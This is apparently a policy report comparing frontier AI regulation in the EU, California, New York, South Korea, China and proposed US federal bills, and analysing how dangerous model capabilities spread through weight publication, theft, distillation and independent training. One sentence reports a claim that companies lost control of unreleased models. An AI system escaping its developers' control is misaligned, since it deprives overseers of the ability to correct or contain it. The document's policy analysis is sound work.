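The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classified testing but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The think tank proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from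 AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The think tank considers the added delay manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

This would make technical errors less likely, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds these centres, so the assessors would be checking their sponsor's work.

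The think tank also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. This is the easier reform because a list of qualifying functions, such as running a water system or clearing payments, would reveal nothing about the tests. It would also let a small utility that the AI companies have never dealt with show that it qualifies.

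## Duties of the top tier and powers to enforce them

A model enters the EU's top tier because of its training compute or because the Commission designates it. Its provider must then meet the duties that Article 53 of the AI Act sets for all general-purpose models and the additional duties that Article 55 sets for those with systemic risk. The provider doesn't need permission to release the model, but the EU checks compliance, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers or require them to withdraw a model. No US federal law gives officials comparable powers, although three bills drafted in 2026 would let them block a dangerous model.

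### What Article 53 requires of every provider

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model has to

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
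- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 54 adds that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

These duties hardly affect who can get hold of a model. The copyright policy and the public summary mainly protect authors. The duty to inform other companies is closest to a safety rule, because a medical software firm could learn that the developer never tested the model on drug doses.

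### What Article 55 adds for systemic risk

The top tier's extra duties concern safety more directly, but only some of them limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

| Duty under Article 55 | What the provider has to do | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Indirect: a bad result can delay or prevent a release |
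| Risk assessment and mitigation | Study the systemic risks of developing, releasing and using the model, and reduce them | Depends on the measure: withholding the weights limits spread, while a filter only makes hosted use safer |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" | Small: a report of stolen weights warns others but doesn't recover them |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Direct: it makes the weights harder to steal |

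Article 55 states these duties in a few lines, without numbers. For example, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which could mean protection against ordinary criminals or against a foreign intelligence service. A provider that wants more certainty can follow the Code of Practice; otherwise it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

### How the Code turns these duties into steps

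A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must complete this within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, which may be long before the model is finished. The framework sets out when the company will test the model during development and who in the company is responsible for each risk.

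The most important part of the framework is a set of risk tiers. For each systemic risk the company has identified, including the four that the Code specifies, it normally defines measurable levels of ability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then decides which levels are acceptable and with what safeguards.

Suppose a company sorts models into three tiers by hacking ability. A tier 1 model can exploit known software flaws, a tier 2 model can find new ones with an expert's guidance, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended network by itself. The company considers its existing safeguards good enough for tier 2 but not for tier 3. It sets the start of tier 3 at a 50% success rate on a set of test attacks, and its new model succeeds in 42% of them. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the company has chosen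 a margin of ten percentage points, it has to treat the model as tier 3 and hold it back until stronger safeguards are in place.

This limit does constrain release, but the company sets it. A competitor that put tier 3 at 70% and used a margin of five points could release the same model immediately. The AI Office receives both frameworks unredacted and can press the more lenient company to justify its choice, but it has no common figure to hold both companies to.

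Independent outside experts usually have to test the model as well. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and screening what users ask and what the model answers. Refusals and screening make a model safer while the company hosts it, but they do little once someone else has the weights. The Code also gives examples that directly limit a model's spread, such as giving access only to vetted users at first, widening access gradually, or withholding the weights from public download.

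Each company states which kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to stop, and these must include outside criminals and its own employees. The Code lists measures such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting them, and limiting which staff can reach them. The duty to protect the weights ends if the company publishes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. That reasoning holds for general ability, but it is less convincing for a model that is weaker overall yet unusually good at, say, designing toxins. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths.

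By the time the model goes on the market, the company has to send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore not see the full safety argument until after the public has started using the model.

The Code also sets deadlines for initial reports of serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Because thieves can copy weights within hours, the report would be too late to stop the first copies, but it could still warn governments and likely targets.

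### Who signed and who refused

Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Microsoft and IBM also signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. The initial list included no Chinese developer.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to Christoph, the Commission intends to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information, with more detailed questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when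 it sets a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only talk to providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained formal powers, which the Act arranges roughly in order of severity:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.
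3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before using the powers in Articles 92 and 93, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

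The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. EU law allows higher maximum fines for breaches of privacy rules (4%) and of the Digital Services Act (6%).

A provider can also be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101, which governs fines on these providers, sets the same 3% maximum for such refusals as for other violations. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures appear in Article 99, where they apply to misleading answers to national authorities.

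The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models were in the top tier, prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of top-tier models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for reports from companies that build on the models.

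This was a quick start, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with an informal "technical compliance dialogue" and turn to its formal powers if the dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that fines could take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's duties taking effect in 2023, but didn't fine the company until December 2025.

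The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI had found 12 developers with models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, so the unit has about three people per developer. They would have to read long technical reports, check the company's tests, and possibly run their own on a model that a much larger team at the company has studied for months. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

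Without enough staff, a regulator can inspect models much less effectively than the text of Article 92 implies. Understaffing does less to weaken the power to demand documents, because even a small office can compare a dozen companies' frameworks and ask why one company has set its risk threshold so much higher than the rest.

### California, New York, South Korea and China

The two US states rely mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and can face a penalty for not following it. South Korea requires risk management but makes much less of it public. China has no compute tier and instead makes companies register services before offering them to the public.

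| | California | New York (from January 2027) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Close to California's | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry | Pass a security assessment and register the service |
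| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | None in the AI statute | Set by general cybersecurity rules |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Yes, by refusing registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity |

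Before SB 53, California considered much stronger rules. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to undergo outside audits and prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A new state board would have overseen the developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53 kept the idea of a safety plan but dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

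A Californian company can therefore publish a weak plan that covers the required subjects, follow it exactly and break no law. The pressure to write a better one comes from journalists, customers and competitors. Even so, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

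South Korea's fine is too small to influence a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, renting the chips alone for such a run costs about 8,000 times the maximum fine. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's practical force comes from the ministry's power to investigate and issue orders, and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with a government that buys and subsidizes a lot of AI.

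China's system dates from rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public submits a security assessment to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and waits for registration. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the risks it lists concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information.

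In one respect this is the strictest of the four systems, since the regulator can keep a service off the market. But only public use triggers the duty to register. A Chinese company could train the most powerful model in the world and use it for its own research without registering it, while a harmless chatbot for a small shop's customers might need to be registered. The rules therefore address worries about what people read much better than worries about a few people gaining a dangerous ability.

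### The White House accord and its deadlines

At the federal level, the United States still relies on promises. The September 2026 accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed on dates in December. The list of companies is unchanged, except that it names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

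By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would check. An auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but it would then be checking its own work for a client that pays it. The companies also haven't set a date by which the auditors must finish, and the government can't penalize a company that misses a deadline.

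### Three bills in Congress

All three federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December in the newsletter *Transformer*.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
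| Stage | Revised after a bipartisan July version | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Whom it covers | In the July version, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
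| How the government can block a model | By emergency order, in the July version | By refusing the approval that a release requires | By order of the Commerce Secretary |

#### FRONTIER

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the FRONTIER Act and covers the July version. Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would have to retain a government-licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

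Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a company that spends $20 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing would stay in the bottom tier. If it released nothing, it would have few duties besides reporting incidents. California's definition of a large developer has the same gap, which matters most for a laboratory that plans to build a very powerful model before it has any products.

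The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions reduce the model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard could allow a more dangerous model if it were also more useful. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk closes one gap in the state laws. It includes help with developing a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a criminal's use of a model to prepare an attack on a power grid, even if the criminal directs every step.

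A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on the basis of a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

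The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of great harm, so almost any model that poses one could be said to pose a present risk. The Secretary would prefer that broad reading, and developers would argue that the harm itself has to be close. The courts would probably have to settle the question in the first serious case.

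A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, or up to $900 million over 90 days for a single violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

#### MONITOR

Schiff's bill would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. There is still a large formal difference between the two, because Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licences.

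In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff announced the bill as a way to oversee the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Several leading companies favoured the idea, but Schiff argued that it needed a law because promises wouldn't bind all of them.

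#### SAFE AI

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before companies released or internally used them, which addresses the gap for unreleased models in the EU's rules. Models would have to meet government-written safety standards, whereas FRONTIER has no binding federal standards. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties.

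The bill would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how many resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Together, these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people. Neither of the other bills directly addresses such research.

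The main weakness is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Epoch AI's projected growth rate holds, the largest training run will be about ten times bigger by the time the rest applies. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

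### The dispute over state laws

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier proposals. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from earlier in 2026, would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework proposed up to then, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

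The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, defended the bill as a uniform standard instead of "a fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte, the Republican who led that version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill.

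The Senate has made less progress. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, though those decisions could be challenged in federal court, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

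### Who should do the testing

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE relies on the government. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. Verifiers in such a market could pay enough to attract good engineers, and the market could grow faster than a government agency.

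Competition could also make verifiers more lenient. Under FRONTIER the developer hires its own verifier, and a verifier that finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had similar incentives and gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities. FRONTIER would let the regulator license verifiers and have Congress's audit office report every year on their independence. These safeguards would help, but a licence sets only a minimum standard, and the audit office could report a problem only after it had developed.

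The case for a market in testing is also weaker because there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal rules, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent. But it warns that a rule requiring tests before release is limited by CAISI's capacity to run them. The EU, with 36 evaluators, faces the same problem. If CAISI has too few staff, it must either delay harmless models or approve models it hasn't properly examined.

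### The case for blocking and the charge of entrenchment

The best argument for a power to block is that fines come too late for the harms these laws cover. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills thousands of people, no penalty can undo the deaths, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that its law uses to define a catastrophe.

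Competition strengthens this argument. A company that delays a risky model by three months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company has a reason to release early. An order that applies to every developer with a comparable model removes part of that pressure. ARI also argues that companies haven't been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If that is right, outsiders can't rely on companies to recognize when they should stop.

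Opponents also have good arguments. The government's tests can be wrong, and blocking a useful model does harm, for example by denying hospitals and banks a better tool for finding software flaws. Officials could also abuse the power. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could be lenient with the president's allies and strict with critics. FRONTIER's time limits and court review would make abuse harder. A licensing system would need similar protections, because an agency can do as much damage by leaving an application unanswered as by refusing it.

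Another objection is that such rules protect large companies from new competitors. Suppose complying with a licensing system costs $20 million a year. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI, this is 0.2% of its budget. For a start-up whose main expense is one training run of $160 million, it is more than 12%. Waiting is also more expensive for the start-up, which may have no income until the government approves its model, while an established company can keep selling its existing models. Large AI companies have often asked for regulation, which makes critics suspicious of their motives.

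The sponsors of FRONTIER answer that their bill leaves small companies alone. Representative Franklin, a supporter, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it focuses on the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which will never train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It is weaker for the few that want to compete at the frontier, since they would take on new duties in stages as they grew. However, the most expensive duties would start only above $5 billion in revenue.

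The argument that regulation entrenches incumbents is most convincing against licensing, which makes every developer wait for approval even if its model is harmless. It is much weaker against an emergency power that the government uses only when it finds a serious danger, but the government may find the danger too late. A company can switch off a hosted model within minutes of receiving an order, but if it has already published the weights, or a thief has copied them, the order applies to only one of many copies.

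## What proliferation means and the routes by which models spread

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, by any route. An order to withdraw a model can't stop a developer elsewhere from building an equally capable one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to cost, because far more people can afford to misuse a leading model than to make one.

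### A capability, its copies and its uses

The definition concerns the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than of model weights. If a million people download a harmless translation model, its weights have spread but no dangerous capability has. If one company's model can break into networks and a second company trains its own model to do so equally well, the capability has proliferated even though the second company never obtained the first one's weights.

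Diffusion is the wide use of a technology for good purposes, such as hospitals using a model to find security flaws in their systems. The same release often causes both diffusion and proliferation, because an extortionist can use the model to find those flaws first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the loss of beneficial uses as a drawback of limiting how AI systems spread, and adds that such limits become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

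In policy, containment means limiting a capability to a small number of people or organizations. Engineers also use the word for isolating a running model in a test environment. This is a separate problem, because a developer can isolate a model perfectly during testing and then publish its weights. Özcan and Behrens use the policy sense in *AI governance challenges part 3* when they call leaked models "impossible to contain".

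Keeping a capability from spreading leaves power with those who still have it. If only three companies and one government have the best hacking model, the public is safer from criminals but not from those four. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list concentration of power among the dangers of advanced AI. Yet their options for limiting proliferation include restricting access to a small set of users, and they acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand government authority.

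Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, expect demands for such authority to keep growing. Governments might start with export controls, then license new models, and end up restricting where researchers can move. Barnett and colleagues predict nearly the opposite, that early oversight could mean less intrusion later, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive. But if the capability becomes cheap anyway, early oversight would only postpone the choice of whether to impose those more invasive controls.

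### Rival states and criminals

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes two dangers of proliferation. Criminals, terrorists and careless developers with access to powerful models could cause a pandemic or a major cyberattack, while US companies could lose their lead if the models spread to a foreign rival.

These actors have very different means. A rival state can buy or smuggle chips, employ spies and spend months training a model, while a criminal gang usually needs a model that somebody else has made. Export controls can slow a state that needs a hundred thousand chips, but they can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on eight. Customer identity checks may keep an amateur from using a hosted model, but they won't stop a state that has its own model.

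Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier policy only has to reach whoever is training the most expensive models at the time. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as one to stop novices from making smallpox with AI, has to reach everyone who can afford that capability, and its price keeps falling. At the halving rate that Epoch AI's researchers estimated for language modelling, an ability that first costs $160 million in chip time, which a rival state could pay, would cost $2.5 million after four years, which a wealthy criminal group could pay.

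Rival states can still share an interest in keeping a capability from terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether their governments could coordinate on this. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges all states to prohibit the proliferation of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by non-state actors. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that this duty covers help from AI models. They consider controls modelled on nuclear inspections insufficient, because a terrorist can run an open-weight model on local hardware, where nobody can detect the misuse.

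### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, as they did with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, with many others to follow as costs fell, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

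A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are even easier to control, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 worldwide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues, however, that smugglers already get around chip controls, that other countries can eventually learn to make the chips, and that better algorithms reduce the need for them.

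Belfield's argument is convincing for the largest training runs, though he accepts that it would weaken if algorithms improved significantly. It doesn't help much with a fixed level of capability. To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

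Nuclear proliferation is also easier to detect than AI proliferation, at least once the technology starts to move. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) points out that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. The data centre for a frontier training run is visible too, but a transfer of the finished weights looks like any other large file transfer. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) expects even training to become harder to detect as smaller, decentralized models improve. Because weights are so easy to copy, the recipient of one undetected transfer can pass them on to any number of others.

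Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civilian and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, so the United States can supply fuel to countries that promise not to enrich uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, since a system that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The closest developers can come to drawing one is to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses that infect humans. Removing data is much less practical for hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same skills.

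Epoch AI found 12 developers with models above the EU's compute threshold, not many more than the nine states with nuclear weapons. But most of the developers are companies with a commercial reason to give customers access, and some publish their models' weights.

AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. Delay is therefore more valuable between rival states, since a model that arrives two years late may no longer matter much. Delay offers less protection against terrorists, because a model good enough to help make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better one appears.

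### Six routes

A capability can spread by six routes, which differ in whom they serve and in what a government can do about them.

| Route | Whom it mainly serves | Can anyone reverse it? | Legal provisions that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Anyone with enough hardware, including criminals | No | Conditions on release |
| Theft of weights | States and skilled criminals, then everyone if the thief publishes | No | Security duties, criminal law |
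| Distillation through hosted access | Companies and states with chips and engineers | The developer can cut off access, but the student model remains | Contract terms, duties to check customers |
| Independent training | States and rich companies first, smaller groups as costs fall | Only by stopping the new developer | Export controls on chips, duties or licences for large training runs |
| Ordinary hosted access | Anyone who can open an account | Mostly: the developer can block a user or withdraw the model | Duties to assess misuse and maintain safeguards |
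| Movement of people and methods | States and companies able to train models | No | Trade-secret law, export controls on technology |

These routes often combine. When a developer shares weights with selected people, one careless recipient can be enough for the weights to spread further. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. This broke Meta's terms, but enforcing them couldn't bring the copies back.

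The next month, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, spending less than $600. They later took their model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety. The code and instructions for making it stayed public, so anyone with the LLaMA weights could repeat the work.

Theft can happen before a model's release, when outsiders may not know what it can do. Belfield measures developers' defences against a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. In September 2024 no company had reached level 3, the level likely to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Stopping the most capable states would take level 5.

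Independent training can spread a capability without access to the original model. In November 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two years later, outside researchers published OpenFold, a similarly capable model that they had trained on much less data. This benefited biology, but a dangerous capability could spread the same way.

Methods can also spread through published papers, stolen documents and engineers who change jobs. AI policy has typically applied non-proliferation to chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends it to algorithms and training data. Barnett and colleagues include tracking the location and employer of key researchers among their options. That would severely restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and a researcher's former colleagues would still know the methods.

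Developers could make a leaked copy less useful by designing weights that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous tasks. Barnett and colleagues put both ideas in their lowest category of readiness, for technologies that don't yet have working prototypes, so for now regulators have to act before the weights leak.

### What the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

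The word "proliferation" doesn't appear in California's SB 53, in New York's final RAISE Act, or in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk or its list of top-tier duties in Article 55. All three laws still deal with parts of the idea. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, cybersecurity for top-tier models should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, and can include protecting algorithms and data sets. California's legislators come closest to describing proliferation in their findings, which AGORA reproduces. They accept that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

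| Route | EU AI Act | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Top-tier providers must assess and reduce the risks, which may mean withholding the weights | Developers must publish a report; large ones must also follow their own safety framework |
| Theft of weights | Top-tier providers must have adequate cybersecurity | Large developers' frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights |
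| Distillation | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Independent training | Duties for a new top-tier model, but no limit on training it | Duties above 10²⁶ operations, but no limit on training |
| Ordinary hosted access | Top-tier providers must assess and reduce misuse | Large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| People and methods | Some protection for algorithms, nothing on people | Nothing |

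The entries for theft don't show how much the reporting rules differ. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and the developer finds out a week later. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has five days to report the breach. The California and New York laws require a report only if the theft has already led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

New York's original act had two stricter provisions, which the state dropped when it adopted California's wording. The New York State Senate's earlier text treated the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The act's definition of a frontier model, given in another Senate text, also included any model distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

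The loss of the distillation clause matters less than it seems. The clause would not have covered Alpaca, which cost less than $600, or the distilled student in the earlier example, which was trained with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost about $2 million. It also placed duties on the student model's developer, although the teacher's developer is the one who can see and stop suspicious requests.

Under one small provision of the final RAISE Act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, according to the New York State Senate's text. This could help the state track the sale of a model between companies, but not the copying of its weights. California's general law even makes it easier for models to spread through the movement of people, because it voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

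### Lower harm without slower spread

A law on systemic risk can make a model safer without changing who has it. Most of the duties on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, such as testing and monitoring, work this way. If testing reveals a flaw that would make a model give dangerous medical advice, the developer can fix it, so the same people use the model with less harm.

Safeguards against misuse restrict one route, ordinary hosted access, but only for the model they protect. Suppose 100 customers of a hosted model try to use it to attack power companies, and its filters stop 95 of them. The law has prevented most of the harm this model would have done. If another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, those 95 can download it and remove its safeguards. The first company still meets all its legal duties and its filters still work, but they no longer keep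 the capability from anyone who can run the other model.

Security measures make a model harder to steal, but they don't stop it from giving dangerous advice to its ordinary users.

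## Rules for releasing model weights openly

The EU expects developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks even if they publish the weights. Since developers can't add filters or switch the model off after release, they have to do nearly all of that work beforehand.

### A decision that nobody can undo

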